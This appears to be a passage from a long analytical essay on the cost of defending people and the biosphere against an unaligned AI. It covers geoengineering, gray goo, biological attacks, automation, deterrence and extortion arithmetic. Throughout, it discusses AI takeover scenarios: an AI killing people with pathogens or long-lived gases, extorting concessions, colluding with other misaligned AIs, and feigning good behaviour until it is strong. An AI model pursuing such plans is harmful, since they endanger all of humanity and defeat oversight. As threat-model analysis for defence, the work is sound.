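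An opponent could shoot down satellites or destroy stations, so a defender would need spares. Flasks would be a useful backup because people can fill them with air samples almost anywhere.

### Why undoing a change costs more

A gas that has spread through the atmosphere is very hard to remove. The atmosphere weighs about five quadrillion tons. Even if filtering a ton of air cost only one cent, filtering the whole atmosphere once would cost about $50 trillion, more than 40% of a year's world output.

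Carbon dioxide is easier to remove than much more dilute gases, but there is far more of it. Doubling its preindustrial concentration adds about 2.2 trillion tons. If machines could capture it for $100 a ton, well below what capture plants charge today, removing that much would cost $220 trillion.

Masking the warming with solar geoengineering would be much cheaper. This means reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by having aircraft release tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer above ordinary weather. De Bolle and Kolemen cite an estimate of $3.5 billion to prepare such a program and $2.25 billion a year to run it. Offsetting the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would require reflecting about 1.7% of sunlight. That might cost more, but even ten times the annual cost would be only 0.02% of world output.

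| Response | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor gases with 200 stations | $0.14 billion a year | Stops nothing by itself |
| Mask warming with reflective particles | $2 billion to $23 billion a year | Warming returns quickly if the program stops |
| Remove a doubling of carbon dioxide | $220 trillion | Requires an enormous new industry |

Masking has a serious weakness in a war, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two and aircraft have to keep replacing them. De Bolle and Kolemen cite a study that found the planet could warm as much as 20 times faster than it does now if a masking program stopped suddenly. An aligned AI that relied on masking would also have to pay to defend those aircraft from its opponent.

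The opposite attack would be to cool the planet on purpose. Researchers have studied how one country might cancel another's cooling, which they call counter-geoengineering. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) describes two ways a country could do this. It could add something that warms the planet, or remove the particles that cool it. The paper classes shooting down the aircraft that spread the particles as military action rather than counter-geoengineering.

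Adding warmth would not restore the sunlight that crops lose. This loss hardly matters if the particles block 1% or 2% of sunlight, but if they blocked much more, people would have to live on food produced without sunlight. Removing the particles would restore both warmth and light.

*Efficacy assessment of Stratospheric Aerosol Scrubbing as a Counter Climate Intervention strategy* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the first test in a climate model of removing cooling particles from the atmosphere. It simulated 20 years of cooling with sulfur dioxide and a defender who released coarser particles. These clump together with the cooling particles, which then reflect less light and fall sooner. Releasing half a ton of coarser particles per ton of sulfur dioxide reduced the cooling effect from 3.3 to 2.3 watts per square meter, or by about 30%. If the reduction grew in proportion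 to the amount released, canceling all of the cooling would take about 1.7 tons per ton of sulfur dioxide. A rich defender could afford that, but nobody knows whether the reduction would keep growing, and no one has tried the method outside a model.

Parker and colleagues argue that the ability to counter a cooling program could prevent one from starting. In their example, one country wants to cool the planet and another does not. If the second country would respond by canceling the effect, the first would end up worse off than if it had done nothing, so it has no reason to begin. They warn that in practice neither country would know how determined the other was, so both might keep escalating, one by cooling more and the other by warming more.

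This deterrent would be weak against an unaligned AI, because a failed attempt would cost it a few billion dollars a year and people would suffer the side effects of an escalating contest. The AI would also have more freedom in what it released. Parker and colleagues think a country could credibly threaten only a countermeasure that was cheap compared with the damage it prevented, had few side effects and wore off about as fast as the thing it countered. They rule out one industrial gas because it stays in the air for over 3,000 years, and compare its large-scale use to a "doomsday device". An AI with no people to protect might be willing to use such a gas.

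Defenders would have time to detect an attack on the climate because its effects would be gradual. Parker and colleagues point out that a single flight has no measurable effect on the climate, and that noticeable cooling would take months or years of flights. A defender watching from orbit should see the aircraft and the haze long before harvests fail. A long-lived gas would also accumulate slowly, but stopping the source would not remove what had already escaped, so early detection is most valuable against the attacks that are hardest to reverse.

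### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, compiled those figures on carbon and oxygen to study a more exotic threat, known as "gray goo". In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler had warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might spread across the planet and turn living things into more machines. Freitas calls this "ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, and in his paper he examines how fast it could happen and whether anyone would have time to stop it.

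Freitas estimates that the simplest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited their growth, the descendants of a single machine could consume all living matter in about two hours. Machines carried by the wind from a single point would need about a month to get around the world, but an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places.

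Heat is a firmer limit. Building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. If the machines worked too fast, they would heat the planet enough for satellites to notice, and eventually enough to burn or boil their own food supply. Freitas calculates the shortest time for the last doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of the biosphere:

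time for last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at the higher temperature − heat it receives from the sun)

| Rise in the Earth's average temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | About 20 months |
| 19°C | About 4 months |
| 39°C | About 7 weeks |
| 92°C, enough to boil water | About 2 weeks |

Freitas treats a rise of 4°C as roughly what people would notice at once, and concludes that machines that kept warming below that level would leave plenty of time for a defense. By the same formulas, the earlier doublings would also have to slow down, so the whole process would take about twice as long as the final doubling.

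The 20-month figure may be too long. Freitas applies the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, but less than a quarter of that matter would end up in machines, and only half of those machines would be built in the last doubling. Counting only the heat from the machines built then would cut 20 months to a little over two. However, today's instruments could detect much less than 4°C of warming. If the machines had to keep warming below 0.2°C, the last doubling would take about 30 years by Freitas's method, or three to four years with the smaller amount of heat.

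The conclusion depends most on how efficient the machines are. If they released 0.1 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100, the last doubling could take 14 hours with a rise of only 4°C. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this, and thought early machines would be unlikely to do much better than living cells. That assumption was reasonable for human engineers, but it is less safe for an AI that does research better than any person.

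Some versions of the threat would also give less warning. Freitas considers floating machines that use sunlight and carbon dioxide and shade the ground below. They could go from blocking 1% of sunlight to nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. Sensitive dust detectors might extend the warning to about 14 hours. A defender could use that time only if the equipment to remove the machines were already in place.

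Freitas recommends continuous infrared monitoring of Earth's whole surface by satellite, research on countermeasures, and a ban on experiments with machines that copy themselves and forage in the wild. Later, people could sample land, sea and air for these machines. The most ambitious version would use a billion trillion microscopic inspectors to visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. The inspectors would fill 1,000 cubic meters and use ten gigawatts of power. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $3.5 billion a year, but nobody knows how to build the inspectors.

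Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but had several concerns about his paper. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up some technologies, objected that a worldwide shield of tiny machines would be too dangerous to use because it might attack the biosphere. In their later book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle argue that defenses should be feasible but would take a lot of work, and that banning the research would mostly hold back the people who would build the defenses.

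Interest in gray goo has since faded. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could not place atoms as precisely as Drexler imagined. In 2004, Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that useful nanotechnology would not need machines that roam and copy themselves, which makes an accident unlikely. Nobody has built anything like the machines in Freitas's paper. His estimates are still useful for thinking about physical limits, but they are a poor basis for a budget.

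Weather satellites now scan most of the planet in infrared every ten or fifteen minutes, so part of the monitoring that Freitas wanted already exists. The satellites would detect something that grew fast and gave off a lot of heat. Mirror bacteria would probably grow too slowly to produce unusual heat, so a defender would have to look for them by sequencing samples of soil and water.

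## What an attack would cost the attacker, and whether it can be prevented

In 2026, machines cannot run for long without people, because human workers operate the power stations, make the chips and do most of the repairs. A plague that killed people and spared machines would therefore soon cut off system B's own supplies, even though system B has no people to lose.

### What an AI would lose without people

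In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra described a milestone called self-sufficient AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches it when an AI population could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and repair one another. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy itself too.

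The AI would not lose everything at once. The times in this table are rough guesses:

| What the AI needs | Who provides it now | When the loss would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Money, contracts and property | Banks, courts and trading partners | At once |
| Electricity | Grid operators, plant staff and fuel suppliers | Days to weeks |
| Cooling and repairs | Technicians and parts makers | Weeks to months |
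| New chips | Chip plants and their many suppliers | Years |

Chips would last longest. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody made more, about half would still work after six years. A small AI might keep running on solar panels and salvaged parts, and rebuild over decades. System B could not safely wait that long, because a pathogen that did not harm its own machines would not harm system A's either.

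Both sides would lose their human workers, so the attack would give B an advantage only if B depended on them less than A did. Suppose people do 60% of the work in A's industry and 20% in B's. If a plague stopped all human work, A would keep 40% of its output and B would keep 80%, and B's share of influence would rise from half to two thirds. If people did 60% of the work on both sides, B would gain no industrial advantage, although A would still have lost the people it serves. Automating A's industry therefore makes an attack less attractive to B.

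Dependence on people does much less to deter attacks that leave many of them alive. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, or become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing them. An AI that needed ten million workers could keep running after most of humanity died, but it would take on the small defense burden of protecting those workers, and its preparations might reveal its plans.

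### How far automation has gone

AI has automated thinking much faster than physical work. In August 2026, Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reported that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems were proving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Factories, by contrast, had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of them fixed in place and built for a few tasks, while about 3.6 billion people had jobs.

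In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how long this gap will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and that repair is a separate obstacle, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a person who can work for decades. Lee also cites a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere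 six years earlier. The company had since grown, but its robots were still far from common.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

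Part of the disagreement is about how many robots an AI would need. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. If manufacturers made 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled production every year after that:

total robots after n years = 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

| Robots needed | Years if production doubles annually | Years if production triples annually |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 7 |
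| 100 million | 14 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 12 |

Cotra's ten-year estimate therefore fits steady doubling only if ten million robots are enough and useful ones are already in production. Growth could be faster. Binder calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and robot production could grow faster than the economy as a whole. But robots that often break down would have to spend much of their time repairing each other. Ten years is possible, but only if engineers solve the hardware problems about as quickly as they have solved the software problems.

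Before fully autonomous robot factories arrive, there may be a stage in which AI directs large numbers of human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts this stage will come first because it requires only better software. Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, and thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people. An AI at this stage would have great power over the economy and a strong reason to keep its workers alive, though that reason would weaken as robots took over their jobs.

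### Why biological attacks are rare

States and terrorists are themselves vulnerable to biological weapons, and they have seldom used them. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, by Olvera, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratory specialists told Olvera that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating their own side beforehand would reveal the plan. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

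*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that discussed further reasons why biological attacks are so rare. Terrorists usually want attention and credit, but people might not notice a biological attack at first or know who was behind it. States may consider such weapons too likely to escalate a war, or may not have worked out how to use them. The participants still concluded that the near-total absence of attacks "has no good explanation", and thought the taboo against biological weapons might be stronger than people often presume.

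Most of these reasons would restrain an AI that depended on people, but few would restrain one that did not.

| Reason for restraint | AI that depends on people | AI with automated industry |
|---|---|---|
| The disease spreads out of control | Strong, because its workers could die | Weak |
| It endangers the attacker's own side | Strong, for the same reason | None |
| It works slowly | Moderate, because defenders can respond | Moderate |
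| Taboo | Moderate, because human partners might abandon it | Weak |
| The attacker gets no credit | None | None |
| Other weapons work better | Depends on the target | Depends on the target |
| Retaliation | Strong | Strong if the defender can reach its machines |

The closest human comparison to an unaligned AI is an apocalyptic group, which may want mass death for its own sake. Buchanan and colleagues report that such groups have been too few and too small to develop effective biological weapons. An unaligned AI with its own industry could be similarly indifferent to human life and have far more resources. The long record of restraint is therefore weak evidence about how such an AI would behave.

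Even states have shown restraint only in using biological weapons, not in preparing them. The American and Soviet programs of the mid-20th century put much of their effort into weapons against crops and livestock. The workshop participants thought North Korea would probably use biological weapons in a large war to make up for its weaker army. An AI that was losing a conflict might reason the same way.

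### Retaliation when only one side can fall ill

System A cannot infect B, but it can attack B's data centers, power stations and factories. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect great powers to fear a rival about to develop superintelligence and to stop it with cyberattacks on its data centers or even physical strikes on its computing and energy supplies. A defender could retaliate for a plague by attacking the same targets.

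A biological attack could not disarm A, since A's missiles and software would survive it. Retaliation is therefore more certain than after a nuclear attack, which can destroy the victim's weapons. It is harder to determine how much damage A would have to threaten to deter an attack.

Suppose B attacks A with a plague, and the resulting lockdown halves A's output, so that B's share of influence rises from half to two thirds. If A then destroys half of B's industry, the two sides are equal again. If respirators and automation limit A's loss to 10%, A has to destroy only a tenth of B's industry to cancel B's gain. Protecting people thus makes retaliation more effective, because a smaller strike is enough to cancel the attacker's gain.

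Retaliation has several weaknesses as a deterrent. A must tell an attack from a natural outbreak and work out who was responsible, which could take months. B could keep copies of its software in many places, so a strike might destroy some of its factories without threatening its existence. B could also strike back at A's power stations, and a long blackout would harm people more than machines that can be switched off and restarted.

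Deterrence also requires that B expect to be left alone if it does not attack. If A plans to destroy every unaligned AI it finds, B has nothing to lose by attacking first. That policy therefore weakens deterrence against any unaligned AI already strong enough to fight back. A would have to either stop B early or offer it a future it would not want to risk losing.

The other way to deter an attack is to make it unlikely to work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that threats of punishment and efforts to keep weapons out of attackers' hands are no longer enough against biological attacks, because attackers may stay hidden and some are willing to take great risks. It proposes combining prevention, detection, response and recovery so that attackers lose confidence that a plague would gain them anything. The paper is about human attackers, but its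 reasoning applies even better to an AI that cares only about influence. Such an AI has no anger or desire for revenge to satisfy, so it should drop a plan once the expected gain is too small.

### What a threat is worth

System B could profit from a biological weapon without using it. If an attack would succeed with probability p and cause a loss L, the human side should be willing to pay up to:

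value of avoiding the attack = p × L

The loss from COVID-19 is a low starting point for L. According to figures that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite, the pandemic caused at least seven million reported deaths and about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If an attack had a 10% chance of causing the same economic loss, preventing the attack would be worth up to $1.4 trillion, before counting any deaths. Respirators for everyone on Earth would cost at most $80 billion a year.

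A deadlier attack would command a far higher price. The next table values each life at $1 million, a round number well below what US agencies use. The probabilities and death tolls are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Defenses | Chance of success (p) | Deaths if it succeeds | Value of avoiding it (pL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4 billion | $2,000 trillion |
| Respirators and clean air | 25% | 400 million | $100 trillion |
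| The same, plus early detection and fast vaccines | 10% | 40 million | $4 trillion |

Without defenses, avoiding the attack would be worth about 17 years of world output. Nobody could pay that in cash, so the human side would have to give up territory, computing power or a share of the long-term future instead. With all the defenses in place, the price would fall by a factor of 500, to about 3% of one year's output. The drop is this large because defense lowers both p and L.

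If the attack would destroy everything the human side has, the share it could justify giving up depends only on p. A 50% chance of losing everything would justify giving up as much as half, and a 1% chance would justify giving up as much as 1%.

The formula assumes that B will certainly attack if people refuse to pay and certainly will not if they pay. But B might be bluffing, or might take the payment and attack later. If the chance of an attack were 40% after a refusal and 10% after a payment, paying would remove only 30 percentage points of risk and would be worth 0.3 × pL. B could also come back the next year with a new demand, made stronger by the last payment. However, people who dread a catastrophe might pay more than pL to avoid the gamble, as the fictional Elara-3 did.

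Defense can also turn a real threat into a bluff. Suppose a successful attack would raise B's share of influence by 17 percentage points, and retaliation would cost B 5 points whether or not the attack worked:

B's expected gain = p × 17 − 5

If p is 50%, B expects to gain 3.5 points, so the threat is credible. If p is 20%, B expects to lose 1.6 points and would be better off doing nothing. The threat stops being credible when p falls below about 29%, so the defenders can remove B's leverage without a perfect barrier.

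B might try to restore that leverage by committing to attack even at a loss. A could respond by committing never to give in, which would make threats pointless if B believed it. But if both sides made such commitments, the attack would go ahead and both would lose. Strong defenses are safer because they limit the damage when bargaining fails.

Making a threat also has a drawback for B. Buchanan and colleagues note that states with biological weapons almost never admit to having them, unlike states with nuclear weapons. To convince people that it had such a weapon, B might have to reveal enough for A to start work on a vaccine.

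### Stopping an attack at its source

The defenders would avoid most of these costs if nobody could make the weapon. Much biological research depends on companies that make DNA to order, and these companies can check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to require these checks and to base them on what a sequence does, not only on a list of known pathogens. They would also require sellers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, to verify buyers and build in technical safeguards. They want safety rules to cover every laboratory, including "cloud labs", where automated equipment runs experiments that customers order remotely.

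These controls are cheap compared with protecting every person. If DNA companies worldwide sold $5 billion of products a year and screening added 5% to their costs, screening would cost $250 million a year, or about 0.0002% of world output.

The number of people to oversee is also small. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans had the skills and laboratory access to misuse the genetic code of viruses. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if private companies are included. Michael Montague, who assumed that the work is harder and that colleagues would notice it, estimated only 40 to 70. At $10,000 per person, security for 30,000 people would cost $300 million a year.

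These controls would stop being effective once system B had its own laboratories and suppliers, so they are most useful while a plague would still hurt the AI itself. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take steps toward self-sufficiency, which could warn people that this period was ending.

A large majority could also stop a dangerous minority directly. If the humans in Christiano's example spent 5% of their resources on finding and disabling the AI that holds 1%, they would spend about five times everything it owned. When A and B have equal resources, 5% of A's resources is a twentieth of B's. Acting early would take so many fewer resources that it would be worth trying even if it often failed.

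Stopping an opponent is difficult because it requires the majority to act together, while copying the opponent's strategy does not. It takes resources, and every group would prefer that another group provide them. The groups would also have to agree on which AI was dangerous, and an AI that expected to be stopped would have good reason to behave well until it was strong.

### Whether good AI systems would stop a bad one

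In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that powerful, well-behaved AI systems might fail to stop a bad one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

Byrnes's first reason is that attacking may be easier than defending, so defenders would need more than equal ability. This is a serious problem for protecting crops and ecosystems, but less serious for protecting human lungs.

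People may also not trust a good AI enough to let it act. If it warned that a rival AI in a foreign data center was preparing an attack, few governments would bomb the site on its word alone, and they might be right not to. An out-of-control AI doesn't need permission and can lie, steal and ignore the law, while a good AI has to work with many people who disagree. Disabling a rival before it attacks requires far more trust than using air filters and respirators, which people can test without relying on an AI's judgment.

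A good AI is also limited to the resources its owners give it, while a bad AI can put everything it has into gaining power. The owners may be reluctant to pay for protection against something that has not happened.

Byrnes also stresses that somebody must keep bad systems from arising. He doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. That leaves more drastic options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AI that humans can no longer correct. With the second option, humans would lose their main safeguard against having misjudged the AI's goals. Byrnes doubts that anyone would carry out such measures well.

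Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic about defense. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argued that if the world's strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it to attack.

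Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack, including a biological one, but doubted that one would exist. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, expected leading AI companies to merge or drive out their competitors, and thought making an AI safe would set a company back more than three months. A friendly AI six months behind might lose to an attack it had not thought of. Kokotajlo also noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because putting everyone in body armor would not be feasible.

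Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters little if an attacker needs years to build up its physical power. If industrial output doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times its rival's output, or 59% of their combined output, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage. A lead in research could be worth much more, because a single discovery might let the leader bypass a defense.

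Davidson and Lukas Finnveden also discussed what would happen if several companies built AI and all of it was misaligned. Finnveden thinks the systems could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson argues that one of them might do better by exposing the others for a reward, and that human courts and contracts could make the offer of a reward more believable than a promise between conspirators. Finnveden favors trying to make these deals but doubts they would work reliably, since people may be unwilling to offer enough or unable to tell which AI is telling the truth.

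In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, objected that people rarely build defenses in advance even when they can. After COVID-19, governments did not invest heavily in fast defenses against the next pandemic. Even if Buterin is right that a friendly AI could install the filters in time, someone would have to ask it to, and pay for them, before the attack.

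## The total bill and its effect on competition with an unaligned AI

Before any attack, the world would pay about $590 billion to $720 billion a year for the defenses described so far, or 0.5% to 0.6% of its output. The triggered costs of a biological attack would range from less than 1% of a year's output, for vaccines, to about three quarters of a year's output, for the most expensive way of surviving a saturating pathogen. Removing enough carbon dioxide to reverse a large change to the climate could cost nearly two years of output.

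### Standing and triggered costs

In the tables below, "published" marks a total that a source calculated for that population. The other figures are extrapolated by multiplying a price by a number of people, workers or sites, and some could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Standing cost | United States, per year | World, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators for everyone | $0.2 billion to $3.4 billion | $4 billion to $80 billion |
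| Indoor air cleaning at 2.5 air changes per hour | $9 billion | $210 billion |
| Detection by sequencing | $0.26 billion (published) to $2.5 billion | $6 billion to $59 billion |
| Reserved vaccine factories | $4.7 billion | $110 billion |
| A year's supply of grain, bought over ten years, plus storage | $4.2 billion | $100 billion |
| A tenth of the methane-protein plants, built over ten years | $0.3 billion | $6 billion |
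| Crop and livestock surveillance | $1.9 billion | $18 billion |
| Safe water for people who lack it | Little | $114 billion (published) |
| Atmospheric monitoring | $5.5 billion | $22 billion |
| DNA screening and laboratory security | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$26 billion to $32 billion** | **$590 billion to $720 billion** |

The US column includes a quarter of the world's cost for atmospheric monitoring and DNA screening, on the assumption that the US pays roughly in line with its share of world output. The total is about 0.1% of US output. The world as a whole would pay a larger share of its output because most people live in poorer countries, where the same filter costs more relative to income.

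Clean air is the largest item. Raising it from 2.5 to 10 air changes per hour would nearly double the world's bill, to just over 1% of output. But governments already pay for some of the defenses, including many of the satellites and farm inspectors. Safe water and cleaner air would also save lives even if no attack came.

| Triggered cost | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Two vaccine doses for everyone | $9 billion to $20 billion | $208 billion to $472 billion |
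| Drugs for people infected before detection | Up to $2 billion | Up to $42 billion |
| A lockdown that halves output for 130 days | $5.3 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Shelter kits for everyone | $0.3 trillion to $3.4 trillion | $8 trillion to $80 trillion |
| Full suits for outdoor workers, for one year | $0.08 trillion to $0.16 trillion | $1.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion |
| Building the remaining food factories | $0.02 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
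| Food from factories, for one year | $0.08 trillion to $0.16 trillion | $2 trillion to $3.9 trillion |
| Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, for one year | Shared | $2 billion (published) to $23 billion |
| Removing a doubling of carbon dioxide | Shared | $220 trillion |

No single attack would trigger every item on the bill. For a contagious disease, the lockdown accounts for about 98% of the cost it would trigger, so the cheapest way to reduce the bill is to make workplaces safe enough to stay open.

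For a saturating pathogen, shelters, suits and factory food would cost $12 trillion to $88 trillion in the first year, or 10% to 74% of world output. If the kits lasted ten years, later years would cost about 4% to 13% of today's output. The kits are counted as triggered costs because Patel and colleagues think stockpiling all the materials in advance is probably not feasible.

### Comparison with existing budgets

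The US health department received $6.7 billion in 2025 for medical countermeasures and related work, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, runs the national stockpile and pays companies to develop emergency medicines. The budget covers chemical and nuclear threats as well as disease, but leaves out military programs. The agencies estimate they need $66.9 billion over the five years to 2029. If funding stayed flat, they would get about half of that.

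Very little of this money goes to the barriers in the first table. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticizes the program for spending mostly on medicines, with a separate development cycle for each pathogen, and for being poorly equipped to invest in physically blocking transmission. ASPR's operating plan (2026) allots $3.2 billion to research, development and procurement, including $10 million for a program on "Disease X", a disease nobody has seen yet. The $10 million understates the effort against new diseases, because about 65% of the five-year estimate is for emerging infections and for technologies that work against several threats.

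The most ambitious American proposal is the Apollo Program for Biodefense, which would cost $100 billion over ten years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former US officials, compares it in *The Athena Agenda* (2022) with the original Apollo program, which cost about $280 billion in today's money. The panel wants at least one candidate vaccine for each of the 26 families of viruses that infect people, along with better respirators, sequencing and cleaner buildings. It says COVID-19 cost the United States more than $16 trillion. This estimate exceeds the $13.8 trillion of lost output worldwide cited earlier, probably because it also puts a money value on deaths and illness.

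| Spending | Per year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian medical countermeasures, 2025 | $6.7 billion | 0.02% |
| Proposed Apollo Program for Biodefense | $10 billion | 0.03% |
| What US agencies say they need, 2025–2029 average | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
| US standing bill | $26 billion to $32 billion | 0.1% |
| US military, 2025 | $954 billion | 3.2% |
| World standing bill | $590 billion to $720 billion | 0.5% to 0.6% |
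| World military, 2025 | $2,887 billion | 2.5% |

Governments spent $352 per person on their militaries in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and military spending. The standing bill for defending humans and the biosphere would be $75 to $90 per person.

Snyder-Beattie has proposed a much cheaper package of respirators, protected buildings and early detection, which would cost less than $1 billion and could be ready by the end of 2027. It is cheaper mostly because it covers less. About $500 million would buy respirators for 30 million American workers, rather than for everyone on Earth. Up to $10 million a year would fund the development of instructions for converting buildings in an emergency, rather than equipping them beforehand. Detection would cost up to $100 million a year. The package would be an excellent first purchase, but it would leave most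 people dependent on staying at home.

The full standing bill is harder to justify by past pandemics alone. Over 20 years, it would cost the world about as much as the output lost to COVID-19. The spending makes more sense as protection against something far deadlier, or against an opponent that might attack repeatedly.

### How a defense burden compounds

A side that spends less on defense can build more factories, which then build more factories. The following model illustrates this with round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

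Suppose that each side's resources grow at a rate r when it reinvests all its output. The unaligned AI reinvests everything, while the human side spends a share d of its output on defense and reinvests the rest. The AI's resources then grow at r and the human side's at r × (1 − d). After T years:

human-to-AI ratio = starting ratio × e^(−d × r × T)

Here e is about 2.718. If r is 30% a year, d is 20% and T is 20 years, the exponent is −1.2 and the ratio of human to AI resources falls to 30% of its starting value. If humans begin with 99% of all resources, they have 99 times as much as the AI at the start and about 30 times as much at the end, or 97% of the total. If they begin with 50%, they end with about 23%.

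The earlier calculation, in which a burden of one tenth left system A with 47% of the influence, counted the lost output only once. If the loss compounded over 20 years at these rates, the same burden would leave A with 35%. Faster growth makes the effect stronger. If both economies could double every year, a 20% burden would cut a side's share from 50% to about 6% over the same period.

### Why a fixed bill does less damage

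The model above assumes that defense takes the same share of output every year, however large the economy becomes. But most of the standing bill would not grow in proportion to output. The number of respirators needed, for example, depends on the number of people, so eight billion people would not need more of them if their side built more factories.

If the bill stays fixed in dollars, the human side loses only about its initial share, once. Imagine setting aside a fifth of all factories at the start and using their output to pay for defense forever. The other four fifths can grow as fast as the opponent's. In the same notation, where d is now the share of output that defense takes in the first year:

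human-to-AI ratio = starting ratio × (1 − d × (1 − e^(−r × T)))

After 20 years at 30% growth, the last term is so small that the ratio falls by almost exactly d.

| Burden in the first year | Start at 99%, constant share | Start at 99%, fixed bill | Start at 50%, constant share | Start at 50%, fixed bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, the standing bill | 99% | 99% | 49% | 50% |
| 13%, a saturating pathogen after the first year | 98% | 99% | 31% | 47% |
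| 20% | 97% | 99% | 23% | 44% |
| 50% | 83% | 98% | 5% | 33% |

By this measure, the standing bill hardly matters, even when the two sides are equal. A permanent lockdown is much worse because it takes a share of everything people would otherwise produce, and growth doesn't shrink that share. Limits on heat and pollution are similar because they restrict growth itself.

Christiano thought people's relative lack of interest in the distant future might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic contest. Wei Dai objected, in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. This objection matters little for a loss of 0.6%, but it matters a good deal for a fixed bill that starts at half of output.

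The model also leaves out everything people buy besides defense. They now consume about three quarters of world output and invest the rest. If they kept doing so for 20 years against an AI that reinvested everything, people who began with a 99% share would end with about 52%, and those who began with 50% would end with 1%. Ordinary consumption would therefore reduce their share far more than buying respirators and filters. But if people held their consumption at today's level while the economy grew, they would pay for it only once, like a fixed defense bill, and a 99% share would fall only to 96%.

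### When the bill depends on the attacker

Some defenses cost more as the attacker does more. Each new pathogen may require another vaccine, for example. Suppose the AI spends a share a of its output on attacks, and every dollar it spends forces the human side to spend k dollars. Attacking now slows the AI's own growth as well:

yearly change in the human-to-AI ratio = a × r × (ratio − k)

If each unit of resources the AI spends on attacks forces the human side to spend k units on defense, the human side's share of total resources grows when it has more than k times the AI's resources and shrinks when it has less. With k at 10, an AI that spends 1% of its output on attacks forces an equal opponent to spend 10% at first. After 20 years at 30% annual growth, the opponent's share has fallen from 50% to 31%. If the human side instead started with 99% of all resources, the AI's share would fall,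 because the AI would still spend 1% of its output on attacks while the human side spent only about 0.1% on defense.

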